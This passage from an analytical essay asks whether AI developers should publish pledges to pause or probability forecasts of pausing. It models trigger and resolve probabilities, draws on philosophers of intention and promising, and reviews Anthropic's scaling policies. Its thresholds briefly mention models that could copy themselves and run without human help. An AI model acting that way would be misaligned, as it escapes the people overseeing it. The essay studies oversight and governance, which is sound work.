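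| Its leaders comply | 90% | 176 |

A company that takes its pledge seriously could have all of these probabilities, except perhaps the 50 percent for the exit clause. Yet together they imply that only about 18 percent of crossings lead to a pause. Even if the probability were 90 percent at every step, only 59 percent of crossings would lead to one.

This chain starts from the crossing alone, because that is what people usually try to forecast. If the trigger is a crossing without adequate safeguards, the chance that safeguards are inadequate belongs in *t* rather than *r*. With the same invented figures, *r* would then be about 25 percent, assuming that the state of the safeguards doesn't affect whether the company notices the crossing. The probability of a pause stays the same, because the lower *t* cancels out the higher *r*.

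Of the 824 crossings that don't lead to a pause, 240 are successes, in which the company recognises the danger and has its safeguards ready. In 200 the company doesn't notice the crossing. In 168 it has already replaced the policy, in 196 it uses an exit clause, and in about 20 its leaders refuse to stop. Someone who knows only the 18 percent probability of pausing can't tell how many of these crossings are successes and how many are failures.

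Some evidence suggests that the first step is fragile. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. With so few respondents, two or three people changing their minds could matter a great deal, and all the respondents worked for the company that would have had to bear the consequences of a different judgement.

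Under Anthropic's old policy those consequences could be severe. Williams and Freund report the argument that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have required very costly protections or even a pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, said in February 2026 that he had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

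The five chances in the table therefore depend on one another. If the invented company deleted its exit clause and nothing else changed, the chance of a pause after a crossing would double to 35 percent. But recognising a crossing and keeping the policy would both become more damaging to the company. If the chance of recognition fell to 60 percent as a result, and the chance that the policy survived fell to 40 percent, only 15 percent of crossings would lead to a pause, fewer than under the original pledge. Karnofsky used a similar argument in favour of the February rewrite. He expected that it would be easier to be honest in risk reports if their conclusions had less drastic consequences for the company. If he is right, the rewrite made Anthropic more likely to recognise a crossing but less likely to pause after recognising it, and its effect on the overall chance of a pause is hard to guess.

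A company may also use an exit clause while sincerely believing in the danger. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposed that building AI quickly had about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic did it and only 60 percent if anyone else in the race did. He argued that stopping alone would be a bad choice on those figures. This reasoning depends on the company's opinion of its rivals, which may well be too low. But by the same reasoning, a company's leaders could be sincere and very worried and still have a low *r* whenever a competitor is close behind.

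Finally, the chain counts only pauses that the pledge causes. A company can also pause after a crossing for its own reasons, so the true *r* is somewhat higher than the product. Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run within three weeks of telling investors that it had met its research threshold, although its policy does not seem to have required the delay. This delay counts towards *r* if the trigger is the research threshold, but towards *q* if the trigger is one of the situations in which the policy promises a delay. Two careful forecasters who choose different triggers could therefore disagree about both *r* and *q* while agreeing exactly on *p*.

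### Dates and definitions

A listener can't interpret a company's stated probability of pausing without knowing what period it covers. A 30 percent chance of pausing by the end of next year would be a remarkable announcement. A 30 percent chance of pausing within ten years would be unremarkable, because it amounts to only about 3.5 percent a year if the chance is constant. If the company instead had a 30 percent chance of pausing every year, it would be 97 percent likely to pause at least once in ten years.

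The definition of a pause can matter just as much. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* counted only halts to large training runs, but they could be of any length, even an afternoon. It was a copy of the Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a chance of 0.1 percent. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* covered any technology company above a certain size and also counted delayed product releases. That market, which had very few traders, stood at 25 percent. The two questions had different deadlines and covered different companies, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. But a company could choose a definition that made it look cautious.

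Some real decisions are hard to classify. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model it called "Model 2", apparently more powerful than the best one it was selling. The company had no plans to release it but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Someone forecasting withheld releases might count this as a pause if safety was the reason, but someone forecasting halts to training would not.

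Whether a halt to training counts as a pause depends on what the company had otherwise planned to do. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed pretraining, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei said that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and had not yet reached it. Outsiders can't check whether this delayed training without knowing the original schedule. A company that counts ordinary gaps between training runs as pauses can forecast a pause with near certainty.

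The probability also depends on which trigger *t* refers to, since most policies have several. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model had therefore reached one threshold but not the next. If a company has two triggers, each with a 30 percent chance of being met, the chance that at least one is met is 51 percent if they are independent and 30 percent if they always occur together.

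To be useful to a listener, a forecast would have to be about as specific as "There is a 30 percent chance that by 31 December 2028 we will have announced, and kept to, a halt of at least three months in all pretraining, for safety reasons."

### Why neither statement contains the other

A statement is informative to the extent that it should change what a listener believes or does. One could then ask whether pledges or forecasts are more informative in general.

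In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell proved that if you can reproduce one source of information, B, from another, A, by throwing away detail or adding random noise, then A is at least as useful as B for any decision. If you can't, there is some decision for which B is more useful. For example, anyone with an accurate thermometer can round its reading to the nearest five degrees, so they have no reason to prefer a thermometer that shows only the rounded figure. But you can't reproduce a rain gauge's reading from a thermometer's, or the reverse, so which is more useful depends on whether you are deciding to take a coat or an umbrella.

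A listener also can't work out a company's resolve from its forecast, or its forecast from its pledge. This would be true even if every company were completely honest, so that a listener could learn *p* exactly from the forecast and *r* exactly from the pledge. The resolute and reluctant companies both forecast 30 percent, although their resolve differs. Similarly, two companies that would certainly pause if the trigger occurred would make identical pledges, even if one had a 1 percent chance of facing the trigger and the other had a 90 percent chance. Real pledges are less reliable than this, because a company can make one without much resolve, and a listener would still lack the information about *t*.

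A listener can learn more from having both a pledge and a forecast, because neither contains the other. If a company forecasts a 30 percent chance of pausing and its pledge is completely reliable, *t*, the probability of the trigger, can't be higher than 0.30, since every trigger would lead to a pause. Outsiders can use this to catch inconsistencies. Jack Clark estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system would train its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Suppose a company accepted that estimate for its own models, pledged to pause if this happened and forecast a 30 percent chance of pausing by the same date. Its forecast would imply at most a 50 percent chance that it would keep its pledge if the trigger occurred.

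### A regulator with an estimate of *t*

Suppose a regulator concludes from its own tests that a company has an 80 percent chance of crossing its threshold without adequate safeguards within two years. The company then forecasts a 30 percent chance of pausing. If the company agrees with the regulator about *t*, its resolve must be between 0.125 and 0.375. Out of 100 possible futures, the trigger occurs in 80, and the company carries on without pausing in 50 to 70 of those.

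This could easily change the regulator's decision. Its policy might be that if the chance of an unprotected crossing without a pause is more than 25 percent, it will ask for a legal power to block training. Before the forecast, it assumed an *r* of 0.75, which makes that chance 20 percent, so it was content to wait. After the forecast, the chance is at least 50 percent, so it asks for the power.

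If the company had made a conditional pledge instead, the regulator might have raised *r* from 0.75 to 0.85. The chance of a crossing without a pause would have fallen from 20 to 12 percent, and the regulator would have kept waiting. A pledge could, however, change the decision of a more suspicious regulator. If the regulator had assumed an *r* of 0.5, it would already have been planning to ask for the power. A convincing pledge that raised *r* to 0.8 would have lowered the chance from 40 to 16 percent and made the power seem unnecessary.

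The first calculation can mislead the regulator because the company based its forecast on its own estimate of *t*, which may differ from the regulator's. If the company thinks *t* is 0.30 and is determined to pause whenever the trigger occurs, it will honestly forecast 30 percent. A regulator that assumed the company shared its own higher estimate would wrongly conclude that the company was quite likely not to pause if the trigger occurred. They would actually disagree about the technology, and the company might be right, since it knows more about its own models. The regulator can't tell weak resolve from a low estimate of *t* unless it asks the company for its estimate.

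### A listener without one

Many people have no useful opinion about *t*, and some of them don't need one. A hospital manager who wants to move patient records onto a company's next model in the spring needs to know how likely a delay is, but not why. A forecast gives him that if it covers the kind of pause and the dates he cares about. He would learn very little from the pledge, because he has no idea whether anything will trigger it.

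A voter may want to know whether the company would behave well in a dangerous situation. She can conclude from a 30 percent forecast of a pause only that *t* × *r* is no more than 0.30, where *t* is the probability that the trigger occurs and *r* is the probability that the company pauses if it does. The trigger can't be 80 percent likely and the company 80 percent likely to respond, for example, because those alone would make the chance of a pause 64 percent. But she can't tell whether the company is likely to respond to a trigger that probably won't occur, or unlikely to respond to one that probably will. The pledge does address her question, though how much she should learn from it depends on how far she trusts the company.

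### The case for each

The best argument for pledges is that they concern the part of the problem that outsiders can't study themselves. METR can test models, and forecasters can argue about the pace of progress, but nobody outside a company can measure what its leaders would do under pressure. If outsiders can estimate *t* reasonably well, it makes sense for the company to supply *r*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. A company could have a high *p* without meeting that demand if it paused only at its own discretion.

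A pledge can also alter the facts it concerns. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's policy made its models harder to jailbreak, for certain dangerous uses, than they would otherwise have been, because people in many different parts of the company knew they had a public target to meet. It is hard to imagine a forecast of 30 percent having the same effect on an engineer. (He was less sure that the effort had been the best use of everyone's time.)

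The best argument for forecasts is that nobody can list in advance every situation in which a company ought to stop. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company alone could be a good idea in some plausible circumstances. But he has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances well enough to put them in a commitment, because they depend on things like the political mood and who would find the evidence convincing. A company can account for these factors in a probability, though it has to leave them out of a pledge. The probability can also reflect what the company knows about its own plans and its progress on safeguards, most of which it would never publish.

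A company's forecast of whether it will pause can be useful even though the company's own choices affect *p*, and a company that dislikes its forecast can act to change it. Amodei made a similar point about AI risk in his November essay, where he rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster because people's choices change the risk. People trying to quit smoking also affect their own chances of success, but they can still estimate those chances sensibly, and their families would probably rather hear that estimate than another promise.

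### Three figures instead of one

A company could avoid much of this confusion by publishing *t*, *r* and *q* separately. For example, it might put a 50 percent chance on the trigger occurring by the end of 2028, a 50 percent chance on pausing pretraining for at least three months if it does, and a 10 percent chance on such a pause if it doesn't. Anyone could then work out that *p* is 30 percent. They could also see that the trigger has a 25 percent chance of occurring without a pause, which they couldn't calculate from *p* alone.

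The separate figures are more informative than the forecast by Blackwell's test, because a listener can calculate *p* from them but can't recover them from *p*. The regulator could also replace the company's *t* with 0.8 and keep its *r* and *q*, which would give a 42 percent chance of a pause and a 40 percent chance of the trigger occurring without one. If the company later lowered its forecast, listeners could see from the separate figures whether it thought the trigger was less likely or had become less willing to pause.

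Stated probabilities can't replace the pledge, because even an *r* of 0.95 is a prediction and not a promise. But a company could make the pledge and also publish its probability of keeping it.

Understandably, no company seems to have done this. An *r* of 0.5 would be embarrassing to publish next to a pledge to pause. A company might be tempted to publish 0.95 instead, and could do so safely as long as the trigger didn't occur. An honest *t* might also show rivals how fast the company expected its models to improve. Publishing ranges instead of single figures would slightly reduce false precision and how much rivals could learn, but it wouldn't remove the embarrassment of a low *r* or the temptation to inflate it. A company unwilling to give an overall *r* could still publish one of the probabilities that make it up, such as the chance that it would use its exit clause, which a listener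 is most likely to be guessing at.

### Karnofsky's remarks as *t* and *r*

Karnofsky came closest to such a disclosure in February 2026, when he explained the new version of Anthropic's policy. He was speaking for himself and used words instead of numbers.

His remark about *t* concerned the two highest thresholds discussed under the old policy, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for automated AI research. He wrote that Anthropic's leadership expected "a reasonable probability" of capabilities that would likely cross them within two years. If "reasonable" means 50 percent and "likely" means 70 percent, the chance of a crossing is about 35 percent, but other readers could defend anything from 15 to 60 percent.

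He added that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers at those thresholds. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it to similar effect. So if the thresholds were crossed, the safeguards would almost certainly not be ready, and *t* for the old pledge was nearly as high as the chance of crossing them.

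He addressed *r* later, when discussing what would happen if other companies adopted similar policies. He did not expect such a policy to make any frontier company stop or slow down alone "by a significant amount". This is close to putting *r* at zero, but it doesn't cover a short pause, a pause that several companies make together, or a pause that a company's leaders choose for their own reasons. He thought this last kind might one day be the best option. Elsewhere in the same piece, he said it was not totally implausible that a few developers far ahead of everyone else would slow down somewhat because of such policies. A fair translation might be an *r* of a few percent for long, solitary pauses that a policy causes, with no estimate for any other kind.

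If *t* is 35 percent and *r* is 3 percent, the remarks imply about a 1 percent chance that the old pledge would lead to a long pause within two years, and about a 34 percent chance that the trigger would occur without such a pause. These figures are based on an interpretation of vague words and could be well off. Still, a listener would have learned much less if Karnofsky had given only the 1 percent figure, since most people would have taken it to mean that the trigger was unlikely.

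Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 may count against Karnofsky's second remark. The company acted alone, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently set itself, and six weeks is much shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old thresholds might require. Whether the delay counts against the remark depends on what Karnofsky meant by "a significant amount", and he didn't give a number for that either.

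## Whether a company can promise a pause it does not expect to carry out

No company has published a low *r* beside its own pledge to pause, so the example here is hypothetical. A company announces that it will pause all pretraining for at least three months if one of its models crosses a dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready. On the same page, it estimates a 40 percent chance that it will pause if this happens.

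The company can publish both sentences without contradicting itself, because a promise is neither true nor false. Still, most readers would feel that the company partly takes back its promise by adding the forecast. It can't explain the low figure by saying that the trigger is unlikely, because 40 percent is the probability of a pause once the trigger has occurred.

### Promises, intentions and predictions

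"I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk" have the same grammar, but the first is normally a prediction and the second expresses an intention. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished them by how a speaker would justify them. The speaker would support the prediction with evidence, such as a queasy stomach, and the intention with a reason for acting, such as wanting some air. If the company says it will pause because its model could help people make weapons, it is giving a reason for pausing, which supports the pledge. If it says that three of its five directors have told colleagues they would vote for a pause, it is giving evidence, which supports the forecast.

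Intentions and predictions also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't fix it. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in his notes. A company that pledges to pause and then carries on is in the shopper's position, and rewriting the policy afterwards is rather like changing the list.

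Promising to do something, unlike only intending to do it, creates an obligation to somebody else. A man who intends to take a walk can change his mind when it starts to rain, but if he has promised to walk with a friend, he needs the friend to release him from the promise.

A speaker can do several of these things with one sentence. In another of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The doctor is telling the patient what will happen, giving the nurse an order, and expressing a decision. A chief executive who says "We will pause" in front of the staff may be doing all of this and also making a promise.

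The philosopher H. P. Grice argued in his lecture "Intention and Uncertainty", which the British Academy published in 1973, that a person intends to do something only if he wills it and believes that his willing it will lead him to do it. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday but may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His listener replies that he should have said he intended to go if he wasn't in prison, or that he hoped to go. By Grice's standard, the company at 40 percent should say that it hopes to pause.

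### The argument that the pledge is insincere

Grice's view supplies the middle step of a short argument against the company. Each line concerns what happens if the trigger occurs.

1. A promise to pause is sincere only if the company intends to pause.
2. The company intends to pause only if it believes that it will.
3. A company that puts 40 percent on pausing does not believe that it will.
4. Therefore its promise is insincere.

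The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending the company has to reject at least one premise. The company can't solve the problem just by changing its stated probability from 40 to 95 percent. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, pointed out that people often promise to do things despite evidence of a significant chance that they won't. They seem insincere if they don't believe they'll succeed, and irrational if they do. *The Promising Puzzle* gives promises to stay faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking as examples, and few people would want to stop making all of these promises.

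### Promising without intending

A man who borrows money with no intention of returning it has still promised to return it, and he still owes it. The first premise therefore has to be limited to sincere promises, as it is above. The American philosopher John Searle allowed for insincere promises by saying that the speaker takes responsibility for intending to do what he promises, whether or not he intends to do it. So even if the argument succeeds, the company is still bound by its pledge. The law also sometimes treats an insincere promise as fraud.

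An institution may be able to promise something sincerely even if no one in it intends to do it. When a finance ministry sells a thirty-year bond, most of the officials involved will have retired before the state has to repay it. Their promise is sincere because they have arranged for somebody to repay it, through taxes, budgets and laws. A company could likewise show good faith by keeping enough cash to survive three months without a new model and by writing the possibility of a delay into its contracts with customers.

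This is a reasonable account of sincerity for institutions, but it doesn't help much when *r* is 40 percent, because arrangements like these ought to raise *r*. If the company has made them and still thinks it probably won't pause, either the arrangements are inadequate or it expects something to override them, and it should tell its listeners what that is.

The company's one good defence is that it published its probability of pausing. People who make insincere promises usually hide their doubts so that others will rely on them, but nobody who reads the company's whole page will be deceived about its doubts. Disclosing those doubts makes the pledge a weaker assurance, however. Outsiders have a right to complain if the company carries on, but the pledge gives them little reason to expect a pause.

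### Intending without expecting

Philosophers disagree most about the second premise. Marušić and Schwenkler take the strongest position in its favour in *Intending is Believing*, holding that intending to do something is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. According to Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya also identify intentions with beliefs, while Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul deny that an intention has to come with any such belief. Clark defends a middle view, that intending entails the belief but isn't the same thing.

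In Bratman's best-known example, from *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he may go onto automatic pilot and ride straight past. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. He still seems to intend to stop, since he plans the rest of his afternoon around it. For Bratman, intentions mainly serve to organise plans in this way, and they can do so without certainty.

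But Bratman also thought it irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it. A company that sees a 60 percent chance that it will continue development and a 40 percent chance that it will pause probably doesn't believe, in the ordinary sense, that it will continue. Similarly, if a coin lands heads six times in ten, few people would say they believe the next toss will be heads. On Bratman's view, then, this company can just about intend to pause, but a company that puts the chance of pausing at 3 percent, the figure Karnofsky's remarks suggested for long, solitary pauses, could not.

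In the bookshop example, the cyclist may fail because he forgets, and a note taped to the handlebars would help. The company, however, expects to remember its pledge and still decide not to pause.

Anscombe thought that even this was possible. A man may be as certain as he can be that he'll break down under torture, and yet be determined not to. She added that St Peter could have accepted Christ's prophecy that Peter would deny him and still have said that he would not do it. These examples refute the second premise if it covers every case. They help a company less, because pressure from investors is easier to resist than torture. Someone who is determined to do something, but expects to freely decide against it later, would normally start acting now to prevent that decision.

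Even a weaker premise, that one must think one will *probably* act, would count against the company. People do say "I will probably go to the store", and they seem to express some kind of intention when they say it. *Uncertainty and Intention* uses sentences like this to argue that philosophers must give up one of two popular claims: that intending implies believing one will act, or that intending commits one to acting. The company can't even say "we will probably pause", because it puts the probability of pausing at 40 percent.

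So the second premise is false, but a slightly weaker version is plausible. Someone who intends to pause must not think a pause is hopeless, and must be willing to act on the intention in the meantime. The published percentage is only rough evidence about the first condition and no evidence about the second.

### Believing against the odds

Whether the third premise holds depends on why the company would not pause in the other 60 percent of cases. Suppose that the trigger occurs on 100 occasions, and that on 55 of them the company is exempt under a clause that lets it out of the pledge when a rival is ahead. The company pauses on 40 of the other 45. Its chance of pausing given the trigger is 40 percent, but its chance of pausing when the pledge requires it is 89 percent. This company believes that it will keep its word, but the 40 percent figure it published is confusing because it counts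 the occasions when the company is exempt.

If the pledge has no exit clause, the company needs a bolder defence, and Marušić provides one. He argues that when doing something is up to us, our practical reasons for doing it help determine whether we can rationally believe that we will. A bride who knows the divorce statistics can still rationally believe that she'll stay married, because she has good reason to stay and because staying is largely up to her.

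If the directors have decisive reasons to pause and a pause is up to them, Marušić's view allows them to believe that they will pause, even though an outsider would put the probability at 40 percent. This defends the pledge, but it also means that the directors shouldn't publish 40 percent as their own estimate. They could publish it as a well-informed outsider's estimate, which might be quite useful, though readers would reasonably ask why the directors were so much more confident than everybody else.

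A more modest option is to promise only to try. D'Cruz and Kalef, in *Promising to Try* (2015), argue that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically withdraw the promise to act and promise to try instead. Marušić had already objected that it is unclear what such a promise commits anyone to. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), Marušić added that when an act is entirely up to us, promising only to try is always wrong, because it misrepresents a choice as a matter of luck.

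His objection applies to only some of a company's promises. Engineers may fail to finish a set of safeguards by a certain date despite their best efforts, so a promise to try is honest. But stopping a training run is easy, so a company that promises to "make every effort" to stop one is treating its own decision as something outside its control.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even if the company can make the pledge sincerely, perhaps it shouldn't. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) introduced Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. In the version told in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019), he is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That is the worst outcome, because nobody would review the book.

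Possibilists say that he ought to accept, since he can accept and write. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write if he accepted. But they also say that he ought to accept and write, which seems to refute their view, since he can't both decline and accept. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would no longer have that reason to decline.

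A company deciding whether to pledge faces a similar choice. The best outcome is that it pledges and then pauses when the trigger occurs. The worst may be that it pledges and carries on, because a regulator who believed the pledge will not have built other protections. Making no pledge falls in between. If these outcomes score 100, 0 and 50, a pledge with a 40 percent chance of being kept averages 40, so an actualist who goes by averages would advise the company not to pledge. If the chance were 60 percent, the actualist would advise it to pledge.

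The scores are invented, and they leave out the possibility that the pledge changes the company's behaviour or that the company would have paused without one. Possibilists also have a serious objection that, on the actualist view, a company could excuse itself from making promises by being unreliable. Actualists can reply that the company still ought to pledge and pause, and does wrong by failing to. They deny only that pledging is an improvement if the company won't then pause.

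Actualism is the better guide for a regulator deciding how far to rely on a pledge, since the regulator can't make the company's later choice for it. The directors can make that choice, so if they say "We shouldn't pledge, because we wouldn't keep it", somebody ought to ask them why they wouldn't. When Anthropic dropped its old commitment to pause, it may have been honest about what it would do, or it may have treated its own future choice as a fact beyond its control.

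Unlike the professor, the company can promise something smaller that it expects to do, such as telling the government within a week that the trigger has occurred.

### The toxin puzzle

A pledge brings many of its benefits at once, in good press, easier recruitment and friendlier officials, while the company has to pause only later, if at all. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka identified a problem with intentions of this kind in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you would have to drink. You are free to change your mind after that.

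By tomorrow afternoon you'll either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so you'll have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You know this tonight, and if you plan to take the money and leave the toxin, you don't intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. He argued that their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

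Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that a state may gain from intending to retaliate if it suffers a nuclear attack, even though it would have no good reason to retaliate afterward. A pledge to pause is also conditional. If the company's leaders can already foresee that they will see no point in stopping when a rival is close behind, they may now be unable to intend to pause, however much they would like the credit for it.

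The company's case differs from the toxin puzzle, mostly in ways that favour the company. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, whereas pausing might prevent a disaster, and the trigger is supposed to identify when that reason for pausing is strongest. Kavka's contract also forbids outside incentives, such as promising a third party that you'll drink, agreeing to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hiring a hitman to make sure you do. A company can use lawful incentives of this kind, and a public promise is already one of them.

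However, the billionaire uses a brain scanner to check that the intention is real before he pays. The public has no such check, so a company can get the benefits of a pledge by publishing it, even if it doesn't intend to pause.

Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, have tried to solve the puzzle by connecting rationally forming an intention with rationally carrying it out. Roughly, they argue that drinking the toxin can be rational if adopting the plan "intend to drink, then drink" leaves you better off than never having adopted it. The plan does, because you end the day ill but a million dollars richer, and since drinking can then be rational, you can intend to do it. Mele (1996) criticises both attempts in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

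This solution works less well for pledges. Suppose the pledge is worth 10 to the company today, a pause would cost it 100, and the trigger has a 5 percent chance of occurring. The expected cost is 5, so making the pledge and meaning it is a good plan in advance. But if the trigger does occur and the company keeps its word, it ends up at minus 90, worse off than if it had never pledged. Gauthier came to think that when someone carries out a plan, doing so must still look better than never having adopted it. Pausing fails that test, unlike drinking the toxin, at least if the company counts only its own gains and losses. A company that also cares about the danger, or about being the sort of company that keeps promises, has other reasons to pause, and it needs those reasons for its pledge to be sincere.

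### Whether an agent can forecast its own choice

The American philosopher Isaac Levi would have objected to the 40 percent on other grounds if the company had published it while making the choice. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he argued that people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their options.

Levi's argument uses a bet. Suppose a director is deciding whether to pause or carry on. The decision is hers, and she prefers to pause. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she chooses to pause. She can buy the ticket and then make that choice, so any price up to £100 is worth paying. If the fair price of a bet measures a person's credence, she must be certain that she will choose to pause. She then no longer regards carrying on as a real possibility, and with only one option left, she has no use for principles of rational choice. To avoid this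 result, Levi gave up assigning probabilities to the options a person is choosing between. He thought these probabilities were useless for deliberation, though he did not say that having them was incoherent.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the step from bets to credences because a bet can interfere with the event being bet on. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. The director's ticket interferes in a similar way, since it pays her to choose the pause. Hájek also thinks people have plenty of evidence about their own choices, including what they did last time and which way they are leaning now.

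Hájek's most awkward point for Levi is that a ban on credences about a choice one is still making would also rule out credences about things that depend closely on that choice. If Hájek is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a credence about whether she will worry. By the same reasoning, directors considering a long pause could have no view about next year's revenue if it depended closely on whether they paused, which would make the company hard to run.

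The dispute isn't over. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce argued against Levi that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replied to Hájek that he had overlooked the most plausible version of the view he attacked.

The company doesn't need to settle whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. Levi agreed that they may do so when they are not deliberating, and nobody at the company is yet choosing between a pause and carrying on, because the trigger has not occurred. The betting argument fails here too, because the director can't buy the ticket today and choose the pause today. If she were in the middle of the real decision, she could make almost any forecast false by making up her mind. For now, what she would pay depends on what she expects the company to do when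 the time comes. She can estimate that from ordinary evidence, such as how the company behaved when it last had to delay a product and how much money it will owe. The estimate is easier to make because the pledge's condition specifies the situation she has to imagine.

Levi's view does contain a warning against treating the stated probability as a reason for or against pausing once the trigger occurs. If a director then asks whether the company should pause, replying that it only ever gave a 40 percent chance of pausing doesn't answer her, because that figure was a forecast of her own decision.

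### Whose forty percent it is

Companies don't have credences in quite the way that people do. Hájek notes that we often attribute beliefs and even credences to groups, and he finds Levi's ban especially implausible for them. But that doesn't settle how to determine a company's credence that it will pause. The chief executive might say 70 percent, the directors might average 40, and the staff, who have seen earlier deadlines pass, might average 15.

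These figures describe different things. If the chief executive makes the decision, his 70 percent is a forecast of his own choice, which tempts him to flatter himself. If the board decides, he is predicting other people's votes. The staff average is a forecast by people who know the company but don't make the decision. It may well be the most accurate of the three, but none of the staff who contributed to it have promised anything.

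Averaging the directors' probabilities of voting for a pause doesn't solve the problem either. If each of five directors has a 40 percent chance of voting for a pause and a majority decides, the chance of a pause is about 32 percent if they vote independently and 40 percent if they always vote together. If three directors are certain to vote for a pause and two against, the average is 60 percent but the pause is certain.

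A board can even vote against a pause when each condition for pausing has majority support. For example, a pledge might require a pause if a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Of three directors, Ann thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate, and Carla thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless. Two of the three accept each condition, but Ben and Carla both conclude that the pledge doesn't require a pause, and they outvote Ann. All three may have backed the pledge sincerely. A forecaster would need to know whether the board votes on each condition separately or only on the pause.

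Whether the pledge is sincere depends on the same details. A chief executive may intend to pause but expect the board to overrule him. He can sincerely promise to argue for a pause, but if he says "We will pause", he is speaking for people he expects to refuse. Marušić's defence doesn't cover him, because the decision is not up to him.

Leaders can sometimes speak for an institution with more authority than this. The philosopher Richard Holton compares two presidents who said that the United States does not torture. George W. Bush was making a factual claim, while Barack Obama was making a commitment. Because Obama was commander in chief, his words also had the force of an order, which he put in writing the same day. A chief executive who could order a pause in this way would be promising something within his own power. But in many companies he would need the board's support, and he or the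 board members may have been replaced by the time the condition for pausing is met.

To publish an honest estimate of its chance of pausing, such as 40 percent, a company would have to say who made the estimate and who will decide whether to pause. It could ask each director to write down, privately and on the same day, the chance that the board would vote for a pause, and then publish the full range of answers. If the answers ran from 5 to 90 percent, the directors would learn how much they disagreed about the pledge before anyone else had to rely on it.

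## What became of the pledges between 2023 and 2026

Outsiders can't ask a company's directors to write down their private estimates, so they must judge its resolve by its actions. The short record begins on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Until the summer of 2026, it mostly concerns that policy, which contained an unusually explicit promise to pause.

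### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its best model, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, including through better algorithms, so the promise also covered more capable models trained on the same chips.

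Anthropic also said that, to determine when to pause, it would test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power. This measure counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them early, with room for a further sixfold increase before it became dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

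If a model triggered a test before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test and amend the policy before resuming training. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If a model had already crossed the next level's threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

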